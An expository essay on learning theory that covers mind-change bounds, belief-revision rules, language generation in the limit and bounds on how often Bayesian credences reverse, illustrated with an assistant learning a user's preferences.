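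Larger ordinals let the learner put off naming a number more than once. Suppose the user has separate notice periods for work meetings and private meetings, and may refuse all meetings of either kind. The assistant first guesses that she refuses everything, with its counter at ω + ω. When she accepts a work meeting at 12 days' notice, the counter falls to ω + 12. The 12 covers later changes to the guess about work meetings, and the ω covers private meetings, about which the assistant still knows nothing. If its guess for work meetings has fallen to 9 days when she accepts a private meeting at 30 days' notice, the counter drops to 30 + 9 = 39, and the bound is finite from then on. *Ordinal mind change complexity of language identification* (Ambainis, Jain and Sharma, 1999) describes the ordinal as a measure of how far a learner must keep revising its estimate of the mind changes to come.

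The calendar problem has no ordinal bound either. The counter would have to fall with each new person, but each new person leaves the assistant with the same problem as before, so no starting value is high enough. For a supervisor, a bound of ω is much more useful than no bound, because it becomes a number after one example. If the first accepted meeting came with 1,000 days' notice, the bound is 1,000. But the supervisor can't use it to plan staffing in advance, because the number depends on that example.

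### Learners that waste no mind changes

A learner can satisfy a bound of ω and still change its mind more often than it needs to. After a meeting at 5 days' notice, five more changes are enough, but a learner could set its counter to 100 and make 100 changes without exceeding ω. To be efficient in Luo and Schulte's sense, a learner must achieve the best possible bound from every point at which its current guess fits the data.

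Luo and Schulte find that bound by sorting the hypotheses into layers. Layer 0 contains every hypothesis that some finite set of examples singles out. Layer 1 contains those that examples can single out once layer 0 is removed, and so on. In three dimensions, three independent vectors rule out everything except the whole space, so the whole space is in layer 0, planes are in layer 1, lines in layer 2 and the origin in layer 3. They prove that the number of the highest layer is the best possible mind-change bound for a learner with unlimited computing power. In the meeting example, the layers run through all the finite numbers, and the bound is ω. In the calendar example, no finite set of people singles out a candidate, so layer 0 is empty and no bound exists.

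Layers also account for mind changes that can occur without nested sets. Suppose the candidates are the set of all even numbers and, for each n, the set {0, 2, 4, ..., 2n, 2n + 1}. None of these sets contains another. But a learner that sees only even numbers must at some point guess "all even numbers", and must then change its mind if an odd number appears.

An efficient learner keeps a guess that fits the data until new data lower the highest layer still possible. Its guess must be the only remaining hypothesis in that layer. In the subspace and meeting examples, that hypothesis is the smallest candidate that contains the data, so the learner's only possible error is to reject something that the target includes.

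If several hypotheses share the highest layer, the learner has to wait. Luo and Schulte show this with patterns such as 1x, where x stands for any non-empty string of 0s and 1s. The pattern 1x covers strings of two or more symbols that begin with 1, x0 covers those that end with 0, and x covers every non-empty string. Suppose the target is x and the examples are 10, 00 and 11. After 10, both 1x and x0 are reasonable guesses. An algorithm by Angluin picks one of them, say 1x. It then has to switch to x0 after 00 and to x after 11, so it changes its mind twice. An efficient learner gives no answer after 10, guesses x0 after 00 and x after 11, so it changes its mind once. An assistant that has to act can't always withhold an answer, although it could ask for confirmation while it waits.

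Finding the best bound can itself be hard. In *Compute Inclusion Depth of a Pattern*, Luo (2005) asks how to compute it for patterns with any number of variables, where it is the length of the longest chain of ever smaller pattern languages from "any string" down to a given pattern. An author's version from 2026 still presents the question as open. For 0x1, the chain has four steps. It runs from all strings to those with at least two symbols, then those with at least two that end in 1, then those with at least three that end in 1, then those with at least three that begin with 0 and end in 1. Luo conjectures that the length is always twice the pattern's length, minus its number of distinct variables, minus one, which gives 6 − 1 − 1 = 4 for 0x1. An exhaustive computer search confirmed the inequality behind this formula for patterns of up to seven symbols. A proof is difficult partly because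 no algorithm can decide in general whether one pattern covers everything that another covers.

### Questions that allow only a few changes

The number of mind changes also depends on the question. Suppose the assistant has to predict whether the user will ever revoke a permission. It can answer "no" until she does and "yes" from then on, so it changes its answer at most once. If the question is whether she will revoke a permission exactly once, the assistant needs at most two changes, from "no" to "yes" after the first time and back to "no" after the second.

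Alexander (2014), in *Guessing, Mind-changing, and the Second Ambiguous Class*, gives the general rule for how many times a guesser must change its mind about whether a history belongs to a set. A set of infinite histories is open if, for every history in it, some finite part is enough to confirm that the history belongs. "She revokes at least once" is open, and so is "she revokes at least twice". Removing the second set from the first gives "exactly once". The k-th level of the difference hierarchy consists of the sets built from k nested open sets by taking the largest, removing the next, putting back the one after that, and so on. Alexander proves that a guesser needs at most k changes exactly when the set or its complement is at level k, and the theorem extends to infinite ordinals. Putnam had found a similar rule for computers. A machine can answer a question with some fixed limit on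 changes exactly when the question can be built with "and", "or" and "not" from simpler ones whose "yes" a computation can confirm, such as whether a program stops.

For other questions, no method guarantees that the assistant will settle on the right answer. If it must predict whether the user will keep revoking permissions forever, an adversarial user can revoke one whenever the assistant predicts that the revoking will stop, and do nothing while it predicts that the revoking will continue. The assistant then either keeps changing its answer forever or settles on a wrong one.

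### Three rules for revising beliefs

The learners above could choose their next guess in any way. A theory of belief revision instead gives a fixed rule for changing beliefs when new information arrives. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023), in *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, compare three such rules for a system that ranks possibilities by plausibility, with ties allowed, and believes whatever is true in all the top-ranked ones.

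- Conditioning deletes every possibility that conflicts with the observation and keeps the order of the others.
- Lexicographic revision deletes nothing. It moves all the possibilities that fit the observation ahead of all those that don't, and keeps the order within each group.
- Minimal revision moves only the most plausible of the fitting possibilities to the top, and leaves the rest of the order unchanged.

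Minimal revision has the advantage of disturbing the system's beliefs least, but *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with only three possibilities that this method can't learn. In the assistant example, the possibilities are that the user lets it act without asking on bills only, on travel only, or on both. The assistant observes only what she allows. Suppose she allows both, but the assistant considers "travel only" most plausible, then "bills only", then "both". The table shows its ranking after each observation, with the most plausible possibility first.

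| Observation | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | travel, bills, both | travel, bills, both | travel, bills, both |
| She allows a bill | bills, both | bills, both, travel | bills, travel, both |
| She allows travel | both | both, travel, bills | travel, bills, both |
| She allows a bill | both | both, bills, travel | bills, travel, both |
| She allows travel | both | both, travel, bills | travel, bills, both |

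The assistant changes its mind twice with conditioning or lexicographic revision, then keeps the right belief. With minimal revision, it changes its mind after every observation and never considers "both" the most plausible. It gives the newest observation too much influence and loses what it learned before, like the excitable assistant that adopted the user's latest answer for every unfamiliar request.

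Minimal revision would fail with any other starting order too. If the user allows only travel, the assistant will see only travel, which is consistent with "travel only" and with "both". To end with the right belief, it must rank "travel only" above "both" from the start. For the same reason, it must rank "bills only" above "both". Each observation then moves one of the narrower possibilities to the top, and "both" stays last even if it is true.

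### Why conditioning and lexicographic revision can learn more

Papadamos and Gierasimczuk cite a proof that conditioning and lexicographic revision are universal, meaning that each can learn every problem that is learnable in the limit, given a suitable starting order. Baccini and colleagues characterise the orders that work. Each possibility needs a finite set of observations, all true of it, such that every other possibility that fits them ranks below it. Once the observations for the true possibility have arrived, conditioning has deleted every other possibility that ranked at or above it. True observations never delete the true possibility, so it then stays on top.

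Lexicographic revision leads to the same beliefs as conditioning while the observations are true. After each observation, the possibilities that fit all the observations so far rank first, in their original order. The top of the ranking is therefore the same as under conditioning, as in the table.

Either method can fail if it starts with a bad order. If the assistant ranks "both" first and the user allows only travel, no observation will contradict "both". Even a good order doesn't limit the number of mind changes. In the calendar example, an assistant that ranks smaller sets as more plausible and uses conditioning guesses exactly the set of people it has seen so far, so it changes its mind each time a new person appears.

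Papadamos and Gierasimczuk also ran simulations on series of 200 random problems, each with about five possibilities and twelve observations. Conditioning found the truth in 94% to 98% of cases, lexicographic revision in 97% to 99%, and minimal revision in 77% to 82%. Some of the problems were impossible to learn, so even the universal methods, conditioning and lexicographic revision, sometimes failed. Minimal revision often works on small problems, though it lacks a general guarantee.

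### When minimal revision succeeds

Baccini and colleagues prove that minimal revision can learn any problem in which each possibility has a finite set of observations that fits it and no other. The system should start with all possibilities ranked equally. The true one then always stays in the top group, and each observation removes the possibilities it contradicts from that group. Once all the identifying observations have arrived, only the truth is left at the top.

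This covers every problem with finitely many possibilities in which the system can observe both what is true and what is false. For example, if the assistant also sees refusals, "travel allowed" and "bills refused" together identify "travel only", and minimal revision works. With infinitely many possibilities, minimal revision can fail even if the system sees refusals.

These problems are easy in the sense that a learner could wait for the identifying observations before answering and never change its mind. Minimal revision can also learn some problems where this isn't possible. If the only candidates are "travel only" and "both", and "travel only" ranks first, the first permission for a bill moves "both" to the top, and later permissions for travel leave it there. Nobody has characterised all the problems that minimal revision can learn.

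### Observations that are later corrected

The guarantee for minimal revision depends on the observations being true. Baccini and colleagues also consider records with finitely many errors, each corrected later. Suppose the assistant sees both permissions and refusals and starts with all four combinations tied. The user allows bills and refuses travel, but the first two reports are false. The next table shows what the assistant believes under each rule.

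| Report | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision | Minimal revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel allowed (false) | travel allowed | travel allowed | travel allowed |
| Bills refused (false) | travel allowed, bills refused | travel allowed, bills refused | travel allowed, bills refused |
| Bills allowed (true) | no possibility left | both allowed | both allowed |
| Travel refused (true), repeated forever | no possibility left | bills allowed, travel refused | travel refused, bills undecided |

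Conditioning eliminates the true possibility at the first false report and can't restore it. Minimal revision incorporates both corrections but doesn't retain the one about bills. When the report about travel arrives, the two possibilities in which she refuses travel are still tied, so they move up together, and no later report separates them. Baccini and colleagues show that every other starting order also fails on this problem, so minimal revision loses its guarantee even with only four possibilities.

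Lexicographic revision reaches the truth because, after any finite record of this kind, its ranking is the same as if the corrected errors had never occurred. It keeps its full learning power provided that the errors end and all are corrected. The number of mind changes has no general limit, since the record may contain any finite number of errors.

A system could also guard against errors by ignoring a report until it has received it several times. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk model this as confirmation bias and show that conditioning and lexicographic revision are then no longer universal, even when all reports are true. If every true report arrives only once, a system that waits for a repeat will never revise its beliefs. Both methods become universal again if every true report keeps recurring.

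## Learning from acceptable examples alone

Suppose an assistant drafts a public post for its user every day. She never comments on the drafts and publishes her own posts instead, so the assistant learns only that her posts met her standards. It can't use the halving algorithm, which requires feedback on which answers were wrong. The number of mistakes it makes can still be bounded, provided it only has to write acceptable posts and doesn't have to work out her standards in full.

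### Producing examples without identifying the rule

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, turned this into a formal problem. A language is any infinite set of strings, and the learner has a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. An opponent picks one language and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as each string appears eventually. In each round the learner outputs a string the opponent hasn't shown. It succeeds if, from some round on, all its outputs belong to the language. They prove that a single algorithm succeeds on every such list. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) points out that identifying the chosen language in the limit, by contrast, is impossible for most families of languages.

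An assistant can make acceptable proposals without knowing the full rule behind them. Suppose a user wants backups at a fixed interval of days, on a schedule that either starts on a certain day or extends back indefinitely. The assistant sees some acceptable days, in any order. After seeing days 3 and 17, it can safely propose day 31, because the 14-day gap must be a multiple of the true interval. It can keep adding 14 forever without knowing the interval or whether there was a first day.

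But an opponent can stop the assistant from ever identifying the schedule, much as in the calendar example. Each time the assistant settles on a first day, the opponent shows it an earlier one.

With a finite list, we can also know in advance how many different examples the learner needs before all its outputs are valid. No such number exists for identification, even with two candidates. If the candidates are "all strings" and "all strings of even length", the opponent can show even-length strings for as long as he likes before revealing which is right. A learner that only has to produce strings can output even-length ones from the start and never be wrong.

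Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm may sacrifice breadth by drawing its outputs from an ever smaller part of the target, so the assistant might end up drafting acceptable posts on a single subject. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) ranks several such tasks by difficulty, from generation at the easy end to identification at the hard end.

### One mistake, possibly very late

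In the two-language example from Kleinberg and colleagues, the learner's only mistake comes when the strings that the languages share run out, which can be arbitrarily late.

For a finite list of candidates, the best guarantee on the time of the last mistake depends on the closure dimension, which is the size of the largest finite overlap among any of them. Kleinberg and colleagues credit this result to *Generation through the lens of learning theory*. The number of mistakes depends on a different quantity.

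### Doubling the weight of neglected candidates

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the obvious substitute for halving can make many mistakes. This rule keeps every candidate that fits the examples and outputs the answer most of them accept. Suppose each round offers two answers. Every remaining candidate except the true one accepts the first, and all but two, including the true one, accept the second. The rule picks the first answer, which is a mistake, and the user's example, the second answer, then eliminates only two candidates. If there are 1,024 candidates at the start, this can happen 511 times.

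Joshi and colleagues fix the problem with weights, and Kleinberg and colleagues adapt their method to languages:

1. Give every candidate language a weight of 1.
2. For each string that hasn't appeared yet, add up the weights of the languages that contain it. Output the string with the highest total.
3. When the example arrives, reduce to zero the weight of every language that doesn't contain it.
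4. Double the weight of every remaining language that didn't contain the output.

The learner can't tell whether its output was a mistake, so it doubles weights either way. If the target is one of the doubled languages, the output was a mistake, and the target now has more influence on later outputs.

For example, suppose there are four possible standards, A, B, C and D. Post p meets A, B and C. Post q meets B, C and D. Post s meets C and D. For each standard, infinitely many posts meet only that standard, such as d1 and d2 for D. The user's true standard is D, and ties go against the assistant.

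| Round | Draft | Her post | Weights of A, B, C, D afterwards | Total weight | Mistakes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | p | q | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | s | s | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | d1 | d2 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 1 |

In round 2, post p has a weight of 2 and post s has a weight of 3, so the assistant drafts s. Under the majority rule, p and s would each have two votes. If ties went to p, the majority rule would draft p in all three rounds and make three mistakes.

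The total weight never rises, either in the table or in general. The learner could have chosen the string that the user shows, so the languages that contain that string weigh no more than those that contain the learner's output. This still holds when languages that contain both are excluded from the comparison. The learner doubles the weight of languages that contain only the shown string and sets the weight of those that contain only the output to zero, so it removes at least as much weight as it adds.

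With N candidates, the total weight starts at N and never rises above it. The target contains every example, so its weight never drops to zero, and it doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes the target's weight is 2^M, which can't exceed N, so M is at most log2 N. For 1,024 candidate standards the limit is ten mistakes, the same limit the halving algorithm guarantees when it receives a correction after every answer.

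For some lists, no learner can do better. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this with a version of the mistake tree in which the opponent always shows a string from the branch the learner's output missed.

On a finite list, the weighted learner also achieves the best possible time of last mistake. If some new string belongs to all the remaining candidates, it has all the weight, so the learner outputs such a string and can't be wrong.

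### Infinite lists

A learner can't give every language on an infinite list a starting weight of 1, because the total would be infinite. Kleinberg and colleagues give the i-th language a starting weight of 1/i², so the weights add up to π²/6, or about 1.64. The learner considers only the first 2^t languages in round t, so it never has to handle the whole list at once.

If the i-th language is the target, the learner can make up to log2 i mistakes before it starts to consider that language. After that, each mistake doubles the language's weight, which cannot exceed 1.64, so the learner can make at most 2 log2 i + 0.72 more mistakes. The limit on total mistakes is therefore about 3 log2 i, which is about 30 for the thousandth language and 60 for the millionth.

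A designer can take advantage of this by putting the more plausible standards first.

### Fewer mistakes or an earlier last mistake

The weighted learner eventually stops making mistakes on an infinite list too, but there is no bound on when the last one comes. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it with a greedy learner adapted from *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). The greedy learner goes down the list and narrows its output to strings shared by every language it keeps, skipping any language that doesn't fit the examples or would leave it with nothing to output. If the correct language is i-th on the list, the greedy learner makes its last mistake by round i − 1 or round m + 1, whichever is later, where m is the size of the largest finite overlap between that language and any group of earlier ones. But it can make up to 2(i − 1) mistakes.

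Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no learner can provide both guarantees. They arrange strings in columns. Language 1 is all of column 1. Language 2 is all of column 2 plus the first n strings of column 1. Language 3 is all of column 3 plus the first n strings of column 1 and the first n² of column 2, and so on.

The opponent begins with the first n strings of column 1. Language 1 consists of the whole column, and no other language contains the rest of it. If the learner then outputs a string outside column 1, the opponent makes language 1 the target. The learner has therefore made a mistake in round n + 1, which is far too late for the first language on the list if n is large. If the learner stays in column 1, its output is wrong for every later language. The opponent then shows the first n² strings of column 2, and the learner faces the same choice between language 2 and all later ones.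 A learner that keeps to its deadlines must favour the earlier language each time, so it makes i − 1 mistakes if the i-th language is the target. It makes 1,000 mistakes for the 1,001st language, compared with about 30 for the weighted learner.

The weighted learner is the better choice for the user if every bad post does the same harm. But if she plans to read drafts closely for a month and then let the assistant publish on its own, it may matter more that the last mistake comes early. Kleinberg and colleagues leave open which compromises between the two are possible.

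### False examples

If the user publishes a post that breaks her own standards, the weighted learner reduces the true standard's weight to zero and can't restore it. A softer version multiplies a language's weight by 1 − γ when the language doesn't contain the example and by 1 + γ when it doesn't contain the output, where the designer chooses γ. With γ = 1/2 and M false examples, the learner makes at most 2(M + log2 N) mistakes. Five bad posts would raise the limit for 1,024 standards from 10 to 30. For an infinite list, the limit is roughly 5 log2 i plus two mistakes for each false example. If false examples never stop, neither limit is finite.

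For some infinite classes, the bound on mistakes is much weaker if it has to hold for every candidate at once. Li, Raman and Tewari (2026), in *No-Regret Language Generation*, define regret as the number of invalid outputs from the learner minus the number of invalid examples, both judged by the same candidate. They construct a class in which a learner makes at most two mistakes if all the examples fit the true candidate. If the examples don't have to fit any candidate, an opponent can force a regret of at least T/3 in T rounds.

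### Learning from correct demonstrations

An assistant usually answers a particular request, and a draft that suits one request may not suit another. Joshi and colleagues study this wider problem, in which the learner receives a question each round, answers it, and then sees one correct answer without finding out whether its own was correct. An unknown reward function determines which answers to each question are correct. The weighted method makes at most log2 N mistakes when there are N candidate reward functions.

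Kleinberg and colleagues show that language generation fits this framework. They treat the list of strings shown so far as the question and count an answer as correct if it belongs to the language and isn't on the list. If the question never changed, the learner could succeed by repeating the first example forever.

Joshi and colleagues make assumptions about what counts as correct, but not about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. This matters because a mathematics question can have millions of correct answers that differ only in wording. Supervised fine-tuning, a common way to train language models on example answers, uses maximum likelihood, which makes the examples as probable as possible under the model. Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail even with only two candidate reward functions.

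For the assistant that handles requests, suppose one candidate accepts only "confirm first" and the other accepts both "confirm first" and "go ahead". The first candidate is true, so every example is "confirm first". The second candidate also fits these examples, so a model that fits them perfectly may still go ahead on a new type of request. The weighted learner answers "confirm first", which both candidates accept.

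Restricting the model to choose evenly among the answers that one candidate accepts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the true candidate accepts 101 answers, a rival accepts 100, and they have one answer in common. If the user always gives that answer, each example has probability 1/100 under the rival and 1/101 under the true candidate. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the rival, and the model gives an unacceptable answer 99% of the time.

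These are worst cases, and a fine-tuned model may do better because its training can favour one well-fitting solution over another. The weighted method is also limited in practice because it must keep a weight for every candidate. Joshi and colleagues estimate log2 N for a neural network at up to 32 times its number of parameters, so a reward model with a billion parameters would have a limit of up to 32 billion mistakes.

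The limit falls if the learner may offer several answers and makes a mistake only when all of them are wrong. With k answers, the limit becomes the logarithm of N to base k + 1. With 1,024 possible standards, an assistant that offers three drafts a day would fail on at most five days, compared with ten if it offered one draft a day.

### Limits that grow with the number of rounds

The bound log2 N is infinite for an infinite class, and the bound 3 log2 i depends on a position i that the user may not know. Li and colleagues therefore ask how many mistakes an opponent can force in T rounds, whichever candidate is the target. They call a class no-regret generatable if a learner can make this number grow more slowly than T.

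Some infinite lists fail this test completely. Suppose the user accepts all but finitely many posts, and the exceptions could be any finite set. For any T, the exceptions could include all of the assistant's first T drafts, so the assistant could make T mistakes in T rounds. This is consistent with the limit of about 3 log2 i because a target that causes many mistakes must be far down the list. With the weighted learner, a target that causes 100 mistakes must be billions of places down.

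A finite Littlestone dimension rules out such failures. For dimension d, Li and colleagues prove a limit on the order of d log(1 + T/d) mistakes in T rounds. An opponent can force m mistakes only if the class can produce at least 2^m different patterns of membership over the strings that the two players use, and the dimension restricts how many patterns are possible. For d = 2, their exact formula gives at most 20 mistakes in 1,000 rounds and 40 in a million. A learner that hears the right answer after every prediction would make at most two, however long it ran. For every d ≥ 2, Li and colleagues also construct a class for which no learner can improve on the d log(1 + T/d) limit by more than a constant factor.

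A small VC dimension gives no such protection. Li and colleagues describe a class of VC dimension one in which an opponent can force a mistake in every round. Each language in the class consists of the opening segments of an endless path of left and right turns, such as L, LR and LRR. Suppose the opponent has shown L and LR. If the learner outputs LRL, or any longer segment that begins with LRL, the opponent shows LRR, and the output is wrong for every path that remains. The opponent can do the same after any output. The VC dimension is one because no pair of segments allows all four combinations: both in the language, only the first, only the second, or neither. If one segment begins with the other, a path that contains the longer also contains the shorter, and otherwise no path contains both.

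A learner may also need to know in advance how long it will run. Suppose possible posts come in blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the user rejects at most one post in each block. An assistant that will run for 100 days can pick a block of at least 100 posts and draft a different one each day, so it makes at most one mistake. An assistant with no end date eventually uses up any block it picks, and it can make another mistake in each new block. Its total number of mistakes therefore has no limit, but Li and colleagues show that a designer can make that total grow as slowly as they like by having the assistant move to a much larger block each time.

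## How often a Bayesian credence can reverse

A Bayesian system holds a credence in each hypothesis and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever evidence arrives. It rarely rules a hypothesis out, so it can go back and forth on one question for as long as evidence keeps coming. Davis (2013), in *Bounding changes in probability over time*, gives the example of a person on a random walk between two barriers, at positions 0 and 50. At position 1, her credence that she will reach 0 first should be 0.98, and at position 49 it should be 0.02. If she happens to wander between these positions many times, her credence will swing between 0.98 and 0.02 each time, without any error on her part.

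The number of reversals in a Bayesian system therefore has no worst-case bound. But the walker has only a 1 in 49 chance of reaching position 49 from position 1 before she hits the barrier at 0, so she should not expect many swings. Similar limits hold for every Bayesian credence.

### Why a credence has no predictable drift

Suppose the assistant has a credence of 0.6 that its user wants to confirm travel bookings, and it is about to see whether she opens the details of a booking. It thinks she will do so with probability 0.8 if she wants to confirm bookings and 0.3 if she doesn't, so the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. If she opens the details, Bayes' rule raises the credence to 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. If she doesn't, the credence falls to 0.12/0.4 = 0.3. The average of the two new credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the original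 credence.

The same holds for any hypothesis H and any set of possible observations y:

Σ P(y) · P(H | y) = Σ P(H and y) = P(H)

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. A Bayesian system's credence is a martingale according to the system's own probabilities. If the system expected its credence to rise to 0.7 on average, its credence should already be 0.7.

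The average of the possible future credences, weighted by their probability, must equal the current credence, but the most likely change can have a known direction. If an assistant has a credence of 0.05 that the user will dispute a payment this year, each month without a dispute should lower that credence slightly, while a dispute would raise it to 1. Carlsmith similarly argues, in an essay on beliefs about AI risk, that people who consider an AI catastrophe unlikely should expect to become less worried as evidence comes in.

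### The chance of one large change

Suppose a credence is now p, and let F be the probability that it will ever reach some higher level q. If it does, the system then assigns the hypothesis a probability of at least q. These cases contribute at least q × F to the total probability that the hypothesis is true, which is p, so F is at most p/q. Davis applies the same reasoning to the probability that the hypothesis is false, and finds that a fall from p to a lower level q has probability at most (1 − p)/(1 − q).

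Carlsmith points out that nobody should therefore think a credence of theirs is more than 50% likely to double, or more than 10% likely to grow tenfold.

These limits multiply when a credence changes several times in a row. A reader commenting on *Predictable updating about AI risk* describes someone whose estimate of a risk alternates between 20% and 30%. Each rise has a probability of at most 2/3 and each fall at most 7/8, so a rise followed by a fall has a probability of at most 7/12. Ten such cycles in a row have a probability of at most about 1 in 220. Someone who expects to alternate like this a few times a week for the next year is not updating as a Bayesian would.

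### The betting argument

Two older theorems count how often a martingale rises across a gap. Choose two levels, a and b, with a below b. An upcrossing is a rise from a or lower to b or higher. For any martingale that can't go below zero, Leike and Hutter give these limits:

- Doob's inequality: the expected number of upcrossings is at most a/(b − a).
- Dubins' inequality: the probability of at least k upcrossings is at most (a/b)^k.

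With a = 0.25 and b = 0.75, the expected number of upcrossings is at most one half, and the probability of k of them is at most (1/3)^k.

A betting argument proves Doob's inequality. A ticket pays one dollar if the hypothesis is true, and its price always equals the system's credence. A trader buys a ticket whenever the price falls to 25 cents and sells it when the price reaches 75 cents, so each upcrossing earns her 50 cents. She can lose money only on a last ticket she never sells, and that loss is at most 25 cents. Because the price is a martingale, her average profit is zero under the system's own probabilities. Her average earnings from upcrossings therefore can't exceed 25 cents, which means the expected number of upcrossings is at most one half.

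Dubins' inequality follows if the trader starts with one dollar and puts all her money into tickets each time. Every upcrossing at least triples her money, so after k of them she has at least 3^k dollars. Since she has only one dollar on average, the probability of k upcrossings is at most 1/3^k.

McDonald, in *On Upcrossing Probabilities*, and Leike and Hutter show that some martingales reach Doob's bound exactly, so the inequality can't be improved in general. A credence is a special case, however, because it can't go below 0 or above 1.

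### Davis's bound on repeated reversals

Because a credence cannot exceed 1, the trader can also profit from falls by buying tickets that pay one dollar if the hypothesis is false. These cost 25 cents when the credence is 0.75 and 75 cents when it is 0.25, so a fall triples her money too. A fall and a rise together multiply it by nine. The probability that a credence of 0.75 falls to 0.25 and then returns to 0.75 is therefore at most 1/9. The probability of two such round trips, or four alternations, is at most 1/81.

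For a band of any width α, Davis shows that round trips are most likely if the band is centred on 0.5. The probability that a credence crosses a given band at least 2k times, counting falls and rises separately, is at most

((1 − α)/(1 + α))^(2k)

The calculation doesn't assume that the observations are independent of each other.

An example adapted from *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) reaches this limit. Two politicians take turns to speak, and the first to make a gaffe loses the election. Each has a 2/3 chance of a gaffe on each turn. Before the first politician speaks, an observer's credence that he will win is 0.25. If he gets through his turn without a gaffe, it rises to 0.75, and if his opponent then gets through hers, it drops back to 0.25. Each crossing has a probability of exactly 1/3. Very small swings can go on much longer.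 If the chance of a gaffe is 1 in 1,000, the credence moves between just below and just above 0.5, probably for a hundred turns.

Leike and Hutter prove a weaker bound, with k in the exponent instead of 2k. They derive it from Dubins' inequality, which applies to any martingale that stays above zero and so doesn't use the fact that a credence cannot exceed 1. They add up these probabilities to show that the expected number of alternations is at most 1/α. The table compares the results for bands of different widths.

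| Width of band (α) | At least one round trip (Davis) | At least five round trips (Davis) | At least five round trips (Leike and Hutter) | Expected crossings, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 13% | 37% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 29% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.002% | 0.4% | 2 |

Davis's bound holds only for a band that stays fixed, although he words his theorem to cover swings that start at any level. Suppose a credence starts at 0.5 and moves up or down by 0.1 with equal probability until it reaches 0 or 1. For α = 0.1 and two alternations, the formula gives an upper bound of 67%. Yet in about 93% of runs, the credence rises by 0.1 and later falls by 0.1. In the remaining runs, it either falls straight to 0 or makes all its falls before its first rise. A supervisor who searches a log for swings from any starting level may therefore find more than the formula allows, even if the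 system updates perfectly. To use the bound, she has to choose a band beforehand, such as 0.25 to 0.75, and count only full crossings of it.

### Movement and uncertainty

A credence can also change a lot without crossing any wide band. Augenblick and Rabin measure a credence's total movement as the sum of its squared changes. They measure uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the credence, so uncertainty is highest, at 0.25, when the credence is 0.5, and zero when it is 0 or 1. They prove that, for a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

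In the travel example, the credence moves from 0.6 to 0.8 with probability 0.6, or to 0.3 with probability 0.4. The expected movement is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.06. Uncertainty starts at 0.24 and becomes 0.16 or 0.21, with an average of 0.18, so its expected reduction is also 0.06. These two expected values always match. Let π be the current credence and π′ the next one. The movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals (2π − 1)(π − π′). The current credence fixes the first factor, and the second is zero on average because the credence is a martingale.

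If the system will eventually learn the answer, its uncertainty ends at zero, so its expected total movement equals its initial uncertainty. A credence that starts at 0.5 has an expected total movement of 0.25, whatever evidence arrives. A round trip from 0.75 to 0.25 and back has a movement of 0.5, twice that expected total.

Augenblick and Rabin also prove that the total movement of a Bayesian credence that starts at 0.5 has at most a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. Their simulations suggest that the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. A credence that changed by 0.1 each time would need more than 200 changes to exceed the proven cutoff. Someone who saw that many could doubt that the system was Bayesian, even though each change was small. Very little movement in a single run doesn't raise the same doubt, because a credence can reach certainty through many tiny steps in one direction.

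The bound depends on squaring the changes before adding them. The sum of their unsquared sizes has no limit, since a credence that takes small enough steps can travel any total distance. The bound also depends on the credence's fixed scale from 0 to 1. An assistant might instead estimate a quantity, such as the most that the user would pay for a hotel room. Augenblick and Rabin show that such an estimate can, with high probability, swing between 0.01 and 0.99 any number of times if the true value might lie far outside that range. If the value must lie between known limits L and U, and the first estimate is v, the expected sum of the estimate's squared changes is at most (U − v)(v − L).

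The equality between movement and uncertainty reduction doesn't depend on what the evidence was, so researchers can use it to test credences whose origin they don't know. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Overreacting to new evidence and giving too little weight to earlier evidence both cause excess movement. Random reporting errors also add movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to account for the whole 20%. When a forecaster's true credence was 0.5, the reported figure would have to vary over almost half the scale. In the prices of a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were almost equal once Augenblick and Rabin had removed rapid fluctuations.

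*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the same test to study whether people's errors depend on the strength of the evidence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the test to language models.

Passing the test doesn't show that credences are accurate. An assistant can pass while ignoring everything its user does at weekends, both approvals and refusals, because its credences are those of a Bayesian who receives less evidence. An assistant that updates correctly on some other user's behaviour can also pass, at least until someone compares its credences with what its own user wants.

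### The total error of a mixture

Reversals matter less if the system predicts well in the meantime. A Bayesian mixture averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighted by its credence in each. Ray Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total error of such a mixture has a finite limit, which depends on w, the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Marcus Hutter later extended the result.

The mixture's probability for any sequence of observations is a weighted sum that includes w times the probability under the true hypothesis, so it is never lower than that term. The usual measure of a forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. By this measure, the mixture loses at most log2(1/w) bits more than a forecaster who knew the truth from the start. For 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, the maximum extra loss is ten bits, however long the system runs.

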